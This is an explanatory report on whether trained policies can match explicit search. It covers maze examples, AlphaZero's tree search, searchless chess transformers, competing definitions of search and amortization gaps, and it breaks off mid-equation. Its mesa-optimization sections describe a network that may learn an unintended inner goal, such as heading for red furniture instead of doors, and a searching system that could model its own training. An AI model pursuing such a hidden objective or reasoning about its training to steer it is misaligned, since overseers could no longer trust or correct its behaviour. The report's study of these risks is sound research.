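# Can a learned policy match explicit search without searching?

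## What are policies, search and mesa-optimization, and where does the question come from?

In artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over several actions. Some programs choose the action by explicit search, which means generating candidate actions or plans, evaluating them and picking one. Others pass the observation through a trained neural network and take the action it outputs. The network needs far less computation, and engineers often train it on the choices of a program that searches. People who build such systems therefore want to know how much quality is lost. Some AI safety researchers also worry that a network trained only to give good answers might end up conducting a search of its own.

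### One maze, two ways of solving it

Take a maze of nine squares in three rows, numbered 1 to 3 along the top, 4 to 6 in the middle and 7 to 9 at the bottom. A walker starts on square 1 and wants to reach the exit on square 3. Walls stand between 2 and 3, between 4 and 5, and between 5 and 8. All other neighbouring squares connect.

A searcher lists the two routes that never enter the same square twice. The route 1-2-5-6-3 takes four steps and the route 1-4-7-8-9-6-3 takes six, so the searcher picks the shorter one and moves to square 2. To do this, it needs a map of the maze and a measure for comparing routes.

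Alternatively, someone can work out the best move from every square in advance and write it down. The walker then reads off the next step without comparing options.

| Square | Next square | Steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 or 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 2 |

The middle column is a policy. The right-hand column is, up to a minus sign, a value function, meaning an estimate of how good a situation will turn out to be. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value of a starting state $s_0$ under a policy $\pi$ as the expected sum of the rewards that the agent collects by following $\pi$ from there:

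$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. If every step in the maze has a reward of −1, square 1 has a value of −4. The subscript $\pi$ shows that the value depends on the policy. A policy that sends the walker round the bottom of the maze gives the same square a value of −6. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value. The expectation sign is there for problems that involve chance, which this maze does not.

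A table works for one small maze, but a table covering every possible maze soon becomes too large to write as the grid grows. A three-by-three grid has twelve places where a wall could stand, which makes 4,096 possible layouts, each with 72 ways to place the start and the exit. A ten-by-ten grid has 180 places for a wall and about 1.5 × 10^54 layouts. Instead of writing a table, one can train a network that takes the walls, the walker's position and the exit as input and outputs a probability for each of the four directions. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its answers on a large sample of mazes are good. After that, choosing a direction in a new maze takes one forward pass, a single run from input to output through a fixed number of layers.

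Researchers call this amortization. Training takes a lot of computation once, and the trained policy can then answer many problems with little computation each, whereas a searcher starts afresh on each problem. A policy is called searchless if it runs without a search program around it, whether or not the network searches internally.

Psychologists make a similar distinction between habit and planning in humans and animals. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) describe the habit system as one that stores values in a look-up table, so it needs little computation but adapts slowly. The planning system uses a model of the world, through tree search or a similar method, and can adapt as soon as the model changes. They recount a study by Adams in which rats learned to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, came to associate that food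 with illness. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing the lever, but rats with extensive training continued. *The Mixed Instrumental Controller* describes a similar effect for a thirsty rat in a T-shaped maze with water at the left end. If the rat has found water there often enough, it tends to keep turning left after the water is gone.

Removing the wall between squares 2 and 3 of the nine-square maze exposes the same weakness. The exit is now two steps from the start. A searcher with an up-to-date map finds the new route at once, but the table still sends the walker from 2 to 5 and round through 6. Other trained policies may not share this weakness. A network that receives the walls as input has the information it needs to find the gap, but whether it does depends on what it learned from the other mazes.

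### Tree search

Most interesting problems have too many possible sequences of actions to list. If every position in a game has 30 legal moves, there are 27,000 continuations three moves deep and 729 million six moves deep. Tree search puts the present situation at the root and draws a branch for each action, leading to the situation that would follow. The program extends the tree some way, estimates how good the outermost positions are, and carries those estimates back to the root to compare the first moves. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) alternates between expanding the tree and evaluating the new positions, and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. *Minibal* (2026), a paper on game-playing programs, describes the classic cycle: select a path down the existing tree, add a new position, play random moves from there to the end of the game, pass the outcome back up the path,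 and repeat.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that became extremely strong at Go, chess and shogi through play against itself, uses a network where the classic method uses random play. One forward pass on a new position yields an estimate of its value and a probability for each move. *AlphaViT* (2024) lists the numbers that the search stores for each action $a$ in a state $s$: the visit count $N$, the total value $W$ of the visits so far, their mean $Q = W/N$, and the network's probability $p$. On its way down the tree the search takes the action with the highest score, and the usual form of that score is

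$$Q_a + C\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1 + N_a}$$

where the subscript marks the action, $n$ is the number of visits to all the actions in that state together, and $C$ is a constant. The first term favours actions that have done well. The second favours actions that the network likes and the search has so far neglected, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. When the budget of simulations runs out, AlphaZero plays the most visited move.

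Search can correct a mistake in the policy that guides it. Suppose the network misjudges the first step in the maze and gives square 4 a probability of 0.7 and square 2 only 0.3. Suppose also that, on a scale from 0 to 1, every evaluation beyond square 2 is 0.8 and every evaluation beyond square 4 is 0.3. With $C = 1$ and unvisited actions given a value of zero, the first four simulations follow the network's probabilities and go to square 4. By the fifth, square 2 has the higher score (0.60 against 0.58). Its high evaluations then keep the search there, and after 18 simulations square 2 has 14 visits and square 4 has 4. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such methods, explains that AlphaZero then uses the visit counts as a training target, so that the network's next initial estimate is closer to the result of the search.

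### What a mesa-optimizer is

Engineers wrote the code for AlphaZero's search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers the case where nobody writes the search and training produces one inside the network. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space", which may consist of outputs, plans, strategies or the like, for elements that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a network's weights, is an optimizer by this definition because it looks for weights that score well on a training objective. If the trained network is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer and calls the training process the base optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues chose "mesa" as the opposite of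 "meta", to name a layer of optimization below the first.

On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, which its behaviour alone does not establish. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but runs no search for ways to do so. A human designer did the searching beforehand. The maze table runs no search either, and Hubinger and colleagues say that a model which learns a separate output for every input will never be a mesa-optimizer. A network that listed routes in its activations (the intermediate numbers of a forward pass) and chose the shortest could be one, even if it made exactly the same moves as the table. The definition also excludes thermostats and other systems that steer towards a goal without trying out alternatives. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* classes these as control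 rather than selection.

Mesa-optimization matters because nobody specifies the inner objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, so the agent could learn either. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may navigate skillfully to the furniture. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes mesa-optimization in much the same terms, as planning a good answer where another model would memorize one, and adds that it can arise in next-word prediction as well as in reinforcement learning (training by reward).

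When would training favour an inner search over stored answers? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the field of candidates. The base optimizer has $P$ bits to spend on an environment with $N$ instances, each of which needs its own policy. Producing a learned algorithm that does $x$ bits of searching when it runs costs $f(x)$, and whatever remains goes into tuning, spread across all the instances. Training then settles on

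$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

A bit of tuning adds only $1/N$ of a bit per instance, while a bit of search ability adds a full bit to every instance. If $f$ is smooth and rises ever more steeply, the base optimizer does best by adding search ability until the next bit would take $N$ bits of its own optimization to produce, so diverse environments favour search. "Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges that its simplifications are questionable, including the assumption that $f$ does not depend on the environment.

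They also argue that training can favour search even in a single maze, if the maze is long and training prefers short programs. A general path-finding program is then shorter than a list of every turn. Our example has only nine squares, too few for this argument to apply. A penalty on running time instead favours answers worked out in advance.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* makes its strongest claim about chess. The best programs of 2019 relied on hand-written tree search. The paper argues that a plain network trained to estimate the value of each move, if it could play well within reasonable limits on computation, would plausibly have to learn something like tree search internally. If that is right, a strong chess policy that is called searchless still does something like search inside the network.

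### The exchange of August 2020

The suggestion that something other than search might do the same job came up in a discussion among AI safety researchers in August 2020. The discussion began with a forum post about experiments that Wang and colleagues at DeepMind had published two years earlier. They used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, on a series of related tasks. A typical task was a bandit problem, in which the player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. After the team froze the weights, the network still improved during each new task, trying the options and settling on the one that paid. Any learning had to be happening in the activations, and the post described this as a fairly clear case of mesa-optimization.

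One reader objected that a crude rule could produce the same behaviour without considering or scoring any plans. Nine times out of ten, the rule would pick the image that has given the best reward over the last ten steps, and otherwise it would pick at random. Demski wrote a follow-up post around this objection and separated mesa-search from mesa-control. Mesa-search seemed to him more dangerous on its face, because a system that plans with a model of the world could include its own training in the model. In theory, training that strongly favoured fast programs might never produce a search, since a stored table of the search's answers could run faster. That would still leave mesa-control systems, which he did not think harmless if they could learn as they ran.

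Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought that people were reading far too much into the experiments. The best policy for a bandit problem has to keep track of past rewards, and reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so basic theory predicts the result. He thought it provided about zero evidence that the weights encoded a search algorithm.

A commenter writing as Vaniver replied to Shah by asking whether Demski's distinction meant much. Vaniver observed that calculus solves many problems exactly and that well-tuned linear estimates solve many of the same problems nearly as well, so learning that a system "can only do linear estimates" is little comfort. Similarly, Vaniver suggested, one could perhaps build a decent approximation of search from parts that only do control, but Vaniver gave no construction.

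Shah maintained that good behaviour in the training environment cannot show whether a network searches. On the usual reading of "search", that depends on the algorithm in the network's weights, and the network may have memorized what good behaviour looks like. The original poster replied with a related OpenAI experiment in which a network learned to find its way through mazes. He found it hard to imagine how a network could locate exits quickly and reliably without doing something that deserved to be called search.

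Shah's argument is stronger for bandits, since running tallies are enough to play them well. Mazes are harder to judge. A policy can easily store the answers for a maze of nine squares, so perfect play there doesn't show whether it searches. Perfect play on new ten-by-ten mazes would rule out a plain table, which could not hold all the answers, but it would still not establish that the policy searches. In a maze without loops, a policy could block off every dead end, then every new dead end this creates, until a single corridor joins the start to the exit. This procedure always finds the way out without comparing routes.

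## What counts as running no search?

Researchers who describe a policy as "without search" may mean that no search program uses the network to choose actions, that the network does not carry out a search internally, in its activations, or that its training did not use search. Most results published as searchless establish only the first of these.

### What the searchless chess networks lack

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to play chess at grandmaster level against humans. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, a very strong chess program, evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. The network learned to predict these evaluations. To choose a move, a small program feeds the network the position with each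 legal move in turn, reads off the predicted chance of winning, and plays the move with the highest.

The training data required a large amount of search. Stockfish produces its evaluations by tree search, and computing the 15.3 billion evaluations in the largest training set would take 8,864 days, or about 24 years, without parallel processing.

It is unclear whether the network searches internally. Ruoss and colleagues note that a transformer may learn to spread the repeated steps of a search across its layers, so more layers would allow a deeper search. They varied the number of layers while holding the number of weights fixed. Networks with 2 and 4 layers solved 54.7% and 40.5% of a set of chess puzzles, while networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5%. The deeper networks' higher scores could come from internal search or from recognising more complicated patterns.

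The program still uses a search engine, Stockfish, to choose moves in some won positions. The network has no memory of its previous moves, so in a completely won position it may switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. When the five best moves all have a predicted winning chance above 99%, the program therefore plays Stockfish's top move. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, later removed this dependence by training their model to output the engine's top move itself.

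Other searchless chess networks also learned from search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes one that learned from Stockfish 17. AlphaZero's policy network can play without its tree, but it learned from the visit counts of tree searches. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) uses what runs during play to divide chess systems into classical engines, neural systems with search and searchless neural systems.

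A policy can be trained without search. Some chess transformers have learned only from records of games, with no engine grading the moves, although the human players presumably did some searching in their heads. Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on bandit problems using rewards rather than a planner's choices. Gradient descent is still a search through possible weights, so "no search in training" can only sensibly mean that no search over actions supplied the training targets.

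Establishing that a network does not search internally requires examining its activations. Erik Jenner and his colleagues have done this kind of work on chess. In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (AXRP, 2024), he starts from networks that play well with a single forward pass per move and asks what they compute in that pass. Whether that computation counts as search depends on the definition of search.

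### Selection and control

Abram Demski tried to clarify this in *Selection vs Control*, his 2019 response to the mesa-optimization paper. He started from Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to measure optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski thought "space of possibilities" means different things for two groups of processes.

His model of a selection process is simulated annealing. The algorithm makes a random change to a candidate solution, scores the result, usually keeps improvements, and accepts worse candidates less and less often. It can construct any candidate in the space and get feedback on it, and only the final output matters. Its success is fairly easy to measure. If the output is the best of 1,024 possible candidates, the process has achieved ten bits of optimization.

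His example of a control process is a heat-seeking missile. It makes only one flight, and each turn affects which turns it can make later. Whoever does the measuring has to imagine the 1,023 worse flights and decide what an unguided flight would look like. Different choices give different numbers of bits.

Demski's other examples are harder to place:

- **A thermostat** senses the temperature and corrects it. Real ones represent the target temperature, but a similar device could work without representing its target in any one place.
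- **A plant** resembles a very complex thermostat. It achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, and no part of it appears to represent a target.
- **A guided missile** may track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula. It then reasons about an objective that it represents, but still compares no alternatives, so it falls outside the definition in "Risks from Learned Optimization".
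- **A chess program** is a control process, because every move in the game counts and it cannot take one back. But it chooses each move by selection, considering many moves that it never plays.

Selection can also include control, the choice of which candidate to evaluate next. When search time is limited, time spent on a poor candidate can't be used on others. AlphaZero makes this kind of choice at every step down the tree, using a formula to select a branch.

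Demski tried several properties that might separate selection from control. One is how accurately options can be evaluated, which is relevant but does not fully separate the two. A typical selection process can evaluate any option perfectly, while a controller learns the full outcome of its choice only when it is too late to change it. As each evaluation takes more time or compute, a search can make fewer of them, and in the limit it has to output one option without testing it. But a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and Demski counts gradient descent and game-tree search as selection even though the first works with noisy feedback and the second cannot measure a move's true quality.

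Demski next considered whether making a choice changes the options available later. Simulated annealing can return to any candidate, which will be as good as before, whereas a chess player who has lost a queen has different options from then on. Bandit problems don't fit this distinction. Pulling one lever doesn't change any lever's payoffs, yet he regards the problem as one of control because the player actually receives each payoff and has to weigh trying something new against collecting the best reward found so far.

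That suggested a distinction between offline and online algorithms. An offline algorithm can produce bad output for a million steps if the final result is good, while an online algorithm has to perform acceptably throughout. Demski found this the best criterion so far, and it handles bandits correctly, but he gave evolution as a counterexample. He considers natural selection obviously a selection process, but it looks much more like an online algorithm because organisms live and die while it runs.

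The post ends with a different suggestion, that the distinction between selection and control may separate kinds of analysis more than kinds of object, though Demski adds that he is probably still somewhat confused. Calling something a selection process describes how it works inside, by trying options and evaluating them. Calling it a control process describes how effective it is from the outside, whatever happens within. The same chess program can therefore be a controller to someone asking how it will do against a human opponent and a selection process to someone studying its game tree.

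If he is right, calling a policy a controller does not answer whether it searches, since a controller may or may not search internally. The absence of internal search has to be defined by what happens inside the policy.

### Rival definitions of search

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, proposed replacing Demski's distinction with one based on whether the options being searched are in the world or in a representation of it. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that does not exceed a reference weight. They can take each rock to a balance, discard it if it is heavier than the reference, and otherwise compare it with the best rock so far. Or they can weigh every rock once, record the weights in a spreadsheet, and make the same comparisons there. Wentworth calls the first method search in the territory and the second search in the map, though both can use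 the same algorithm. The spreadsheet takes more work to set up but can be used to answer other questions later, while the balance doesn't rely on recorded weights that might be wrong.

The distinction helps separate thermostats and missiles, which act on the world directly, from route planners, which work on a stored map. But as one reader pointed out, it does not explain what makes either activity a search.

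Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) defines search narrowly, as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best one. He equates this with Demski's selection. In his view, a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers. He gives gradient descent and A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, as central examples and a thermostat as a central counterexample.

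Wentworth objected that competent planners mostly do not work like this. In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), he describes someone planning a trip to the grocery store. The planner notices that time is scarce and shops are plentiful, finds a gap in the calendar, and then picks a shop near wherever they will be, without listing and scoring whole trips. A* also works without listing whole routes. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it finds routes to intermediate places such as Sacramento and uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next.

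Wentworth therefore defines general-purpose search by its input and output. It takes a goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that achieves it. Such a search is retargetable, meaning that one can give it a different goal and it will plan for that instead. The two definitions classify people differently. Vendrov thinks that human problem solvers are not very search-like, since they may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstraction and analogy, while Wentworth treats them as the model of what search is.

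Computer science had an even broader definition long before this exchange. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), described search as generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until one of them is a solution. They applied this even to solving AX + B = CX + D by rearranging terms. Each line modifies the one before and brings the equation closer to the form "X = something", so they called the process a search tree with one branch at every step. They also wrote that a chess master recognises about 50,000 patterns on the board, each linked to suitable actions, and that this recognition can replace searching through continuations. A searchless network may also be relying on pattern recognition of this kind.

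Biologists have also needed to define search. In *Searching for Fundamentals and Commonalities of Search*, Hutchinson, Stephens and colleagues list a goal, uncertainty about where the goal is, adaptive changes of position and often a rule for stopping. This definition suits an animal looking for food, which searches mainly in its physical surroundings.

How researchers define search affects what they would look for in a network. *Searching for Search* (2022) points out that the candidates in a search need not be solutions. A chess player may run through the threats that any good plan has to meet, and a researcher who looked only for candidate moves would miss this. *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) tries to cover every variant with one definition and concludes that the result is too broad to be useful. The post also notes that one could describe a thermostat as searching over the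 options "up" and "down".

### Five hard cases

A full lookup table, like the maze table from the nine-square example, retrieves an answer without comparing anything, so it does not search in Vendrov's sense or in Newell and Simon's. Whether it does general-purpose search is less clear. A table covering every three-by-three maze, with every pair of start and exit, would have 294,912 entries, and anyone could look up the right step for a new exit. When a reader objected that the general definition seems to include lookup tables, the reply was that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That excludes a small table but not an enormous one. A definition based on inputs and outputs cannot fully distinguish a planner from a complete record of the planner's answers.

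**Gauss-Jordan elimination** is the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, applied systematically. Given x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, subtracting the first equation from the second leaves −2y = −4, so y = 2 and x = 3. The procedure never produces a wrong candidate for x or y. Vendrov thought it strange to call this a search, and objected that Wentworth's definition includes it. Newell and Simon's definition certainly does, since their own example is the same procedure with one unknown.

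Ruoss and colleagues built a policy in which a network scores every legal move. In a typical chess position, the program evaluates about 30 moves and returns the one with the best score, which is a search by the narrow definition. They also trained a version that makes each legal move on an internal board, evaluates the resulting position and picks the move whose result is worst for the opponent. That amounts to a tree search one move deep.

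But a third version takes only the position and outputs a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves in a single forward pass. The program then plays the most probable legal move. If picking the highest number from a list counts as search, then this version searches, and so does every image classifier that picks the most probable label. One could also build a network that outputs all 30 evaluations in one pass and plays exactly the same moves as the version that needs 30 passes, and it would be odd to say that only one of them searches. Vendrov's point that search is a matter of degree helps here, because one comparison among 30 immediate moves is very little search next to the hundreds of simulations that AlphaZero may run for one move.

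**A network whose layers unroll value iteration.** Value iteration is a method for computing a value function by repeated local updates. In the maze, let $d_k(s)$ be the estimated number of steps from square $s$ to the exit after $k$ rounds. The exit always has 0 and every other square starts at infinity. Each round then applies

$$d_{k+1}(s) = 1 + \min_{s' \text{ next to } s} d_k(s')$$

to all squares except the exit. After one round square 6 has a value of 1. After two, squares 5 and 9 have 2, and after five rounds every square has the right number. A network with one layer per round could do all this in a forward pass and then step to the neighbour with the lowest value.

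Such a network uses a map of the maze to compare alternatives at every square, although no external search program is running. If the exit changes, the same layers compute the new route. The network fails only if the exit is further away than its layers can reach. Hubinger and colleagues cite a similar real network, TreeQN, which runs a tree search over its own internal representation of the situation while computing the value of an action. Engineers built this search into TreeQN, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network with enough capacity could learn a similar algorithm.

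An ordinary transformer would have some trouble learning to search. *Searching for Search* notes that each layer has its own weights, so the network would have to learn the same update separately for each round of the search. A search of unlimited length cannot fit into a fixed number of layers, so the network would have to approximate it.

**A model that reasons in text before answering.** A language model writes text one piece at a time, running a forward pass for each piece and reading back what it has written. Schultz and colleagues trained such a model on search trees written out as text. In a single response, the model lists promising moves, works out the positions they lead to, evaluates those positions and carries the results back to the first move. They call this internal search, as opposed to external search, in which a separate program runs MCTS and consults the model. Internal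 search is still search, written out over many forward passes. Other models may write a single chain of reasoning that never considers an alternative, which would not count as search in the narrow sense. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* also distinguishes reasoning in language from predicting a move directly.

The table gives a verdict for each case, with AlphaZero for comparison. "Narrow" is Vendrov's definition and "general" is Wentworth's.

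| Case | Narrow | In the map | General | Newell and Simon | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero with its tree | Yes | Yes | Yes, if one can swap the evaluation function | Yes | Explicit search |
| Full lookup table | No | No | Disputed if it covers many goals, otherwise no | No | Searchless, no internal search |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | No | No | Disputed | Yes, with one branch | No search |
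| Network that scores every legal move | Yes, one move deep | Yes, one move deep | No | Yes, one move deep | Searchless, internal search unknown |
| Layers that unroll value iteration | Yes | Yes | Yes, for exits within reach | Yes | Searchless, with internal search |
| Model that reasons in text | If the text compares options | If the text compares predicted outcomes | If it accepts many kinds of goal | Yes | Search in text, if the text compares options |

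From here on, a policy still counts as searchless if a program scores each available action once and takes the best, but not if the program looks further ahead or the policy writes out reasoning before it answers. This convention follows how chess researchers use the word.

Internal search means that the network's activations generate and compare several options, which may be moves, partial routes, threats or whole plans. This is close to Vendrov's definition, which is useful for studying networks because some systems clearly fail it. His definition also depends on what the network computes, so a table of stored answers does not pass just by giving the right output. This report uses "search in text" for what Schultz and colleagues call internal search. Look-ahead is a weaker property. A network looks ahead if it represents future moves and uses them to choose its current move, even if it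 follows only one line of play. Control means steering along the one path a system actually takes, whether or not the system searches on the way.

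## What does research on amortized inference say is lost?

A searchless policy applies one trained function to every problem, so it cannot do extra computation for a particular one. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have studied what is lost this way in inference, which means working out hidden causes from observations. Their definition of the loss also applies to choosing actions, and their experiments help show which parts of the loss a larger network would remove.

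### Inference as optimization

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, brought the idea to cognitive science with an example in which an enemy tries to bribe military officers. An officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior has defected and 0.3 if the superior is loyal. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5. Suppose both subordinates of a middle-ranking officer have defected. Before this was known, the officer was equally likely to have defected or stayed loyal. The probability that both subordinates defect is 0.7² = 0.49 if the officer has defected and 0.3² = 0.09 if the officer is loyal, so the probability that the officer has defected is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

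Someone who then has to judge the general's loyalty can reuse this answer. Most inference algorithms would start again from the subordinates, and would do twice the work to answer the same question twice. Gershman and Goodman gave 146 people a series of such questions. When a simple question came before a harder one that contained it, people's answers to the first helped to predict their answers to the second (a correlation of 0.28). When the simple question came later, there was no significant correlation. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster if they had already answered the simple one. The correlation is weak, but it depends on the order of the questions, as it would if people were reusing their answers.

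Storing answers is the simplest form of amortization. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes algorithms that do computation in advance so that they can later answer a wide range of questions quickly.

Few real inference problems can be solved with a calculation as short as the one for the officers. Researchers therefore often choose a simple family of probability distributions, such as bell curves with an adjustable mean and width, and look for the member that best fits the observation. This turns inference into an optimization problem, which is to find the $z$ that minimizes an objective $L(z; x)$ for a given $x$. Here $x$ is the observation and $z$ holds the mean and width. In a maze, $x$ could be the layout and $z$ a route.

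The direct method solves each problem separately:

$$z^*(x) = \arg\min_z L(z; x)$$

The amortized method trains a single function $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, to have a low cost on average over the distribution $p(x)$ of problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \left[ L(f_\theta(x); x) \right]$$

If $f$ could take any value at each $x$ independently, the two methods would give the same answers. A real network uses the same weights for every problem, so a change that improves one answer may make another worse. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has since based a safety argument on this distinction.

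*Meta Optimal Transport* (2022) points out that this kind of training needs no solved examples, because the cost function is used to score the network's answers. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) contrasts this with regression, in which the network learns to reproduce a solver's solutions. Ruoss and colleagues trained their searchless chess networks by regression, with Stockfish as the solver.

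Amortized inference became popular through variational autoencoders, which Kingma and Welling and, separately, Rezende and colleagues presented in 2014. The decoder network generates images from a short list of hidden numbers, and the encoder network takes an image and outputs a mean and a variance for each hidden number. Training requires solving this inference problem every time it uses an image. Amos timed an encoder at 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of 1,024 handwritten digits, while a standard optimizer took about 8 seconds to find solutions of the same quality.

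### A gap small enough to work out by hand

Let the cost be $(z - x^2)^2$, and let $x$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The direct method picks $z = x^2$ each time and pays nothing. Suppose the amortized method can only use a straight line, $f(x) = a + bx$. Its mean cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left[(a - b - 1)^2 + a^2 + (a + b - 1)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[2(a-1)^2 + a^2 + 2b^2\right]$$

Any nonzero slope increases the loss, so $b = 0$. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $4(a - 1) + 2a = 0$, so $a = 2/3$. The best line gives the answer 2/3 to every problem, with a mean loss of 2/9.

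The system can then improve each answer with one step of gradient descent. The slope of the loss at $z$ is $2(z - x^2)$, so a step size of 1/4 moves $z$ halfway to the right answer, $x^2$.

| $x$ | Best $z$ | Answer from the line | Cost | After one step | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 5/6 | 1/36 |
| 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 5/6 | 1/36 |

One step reduces the mean loss from 2/9 to 1/18. Each further step divides it by four, so after five steps it is about 0.0002. A more flexible function could eliminate the loss without any steps, since $f(x) = x^2$ is always right. Unlike the trained function, the steps require the system to evaluate the loss, or at least its slope, while it is answering.

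### Splitting the loss in two

The whole 2/9 is an amortization gap, the difference in average loss between the trained function's answers and the best available answers. Sometimes the best available answer is imperfect. If $z$ could not exceed 1/2, the direct method would choose 1/2, 0 and 1/2, for an average loss of 1/6. The best line would give 1/2 every time, for an average loss of 1/4. The limit on $z$ accounts for 1/6, and amortization accounts for the remaining 1/12.

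Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, made the same split for inference. Let $p(x, z)$ be the model's joint probability of an image $x$ and hidden numbers $z$. The ideal answer is the posterior $p(z|x)$, the distribution of the hidden numbers given the image. The encoder instead outputs a simpler distribution $q(z|x)$, and the usual score for it is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

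$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z|x)}\right]$$

Because $p(x,z) = p(z|x)\,p(x)$, this equals

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \log p(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z|x)\big)$$

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the posterior. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so the score can't exceed $\log p(x)$. Let $q^*$ be the best distribution in the chosen family for this particular image. Adding and subtracting its score gives

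$$\underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathrm{ELBO}(q)}_{\text{inference gap}} = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathrm{ELBO}(q^*)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{ELBO}(q^*) - \mathrm{ELBO}(q)}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

The approximation gap would remain even if one optimized the answer for every image separately. The amortization gap is the extra loss from using the network.

To measure both, Cremer and colleagues trained autoencoders on three sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and a simplified version of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. They then estimated $q^*$ by running an optimizer on individual training images until the score stopped improving. The table shows the results in nats for the usual bell-curve family. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

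| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Share due to amortization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| Colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |

The network accounted for a larger share of the total gap as the images became harder to model. With a more flexible family of distributions, the approximation gap on the photographs was 1.60, but the amortization gap was 42.12. If the optimizer sometimes missed $q^*$, the true amortization gaps are larger than these figures.

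The amortization gap depended on the size of the encoder. On images of clothing, widening the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units cut the gap from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. In another test, the team kept a trained decoder for digits and gave it a new encoder with no hidden layers, which could only compute linear functions of the image. The amortization gap was 43.22 nats, while the approximation gap was 1.91.

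All these figures come from images the encoders had trained on. The encoders did worse on new images. A larger encoder had overfitted the training images, so it did much worse on new ones than a standard encoder with a more flexible family of distributions. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends restricting the encoder's capacity to prevent this.

These numbers may not apply directly to policies, because the decoder trains together with the encoder. Cremer and colleagues found that the decoder learns to produce posteriors that suit the chosen family, which keeps the approximation gap small. A chess policy doesn't get this benefit, since the rules of the game are fixed and can't adapt to the network.

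### Policies as amortized inference

Choosing an action becomes an inference problem if one asks which actions an agent probably took, given that it did well. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, review how this works. One adds an imaginary observation, "the behaviour was optimal", and makes its probability proportional to $\exp(R/\alpha)$, where $R$ is the total reward and $\alpha$ is a constant called the temperature. Inferring the actions from this observation leads, in each state $s$, to the objective

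$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \alpha \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(a|s) \,\|\, \pi_0(a|s)\big)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward after taking action $a$, and $\pi_0$ is a prior policy, such as one that picks every action equally often. The objective rewards good actions and penalizes departures from the prior. For a fixed $Q$, the best policy is

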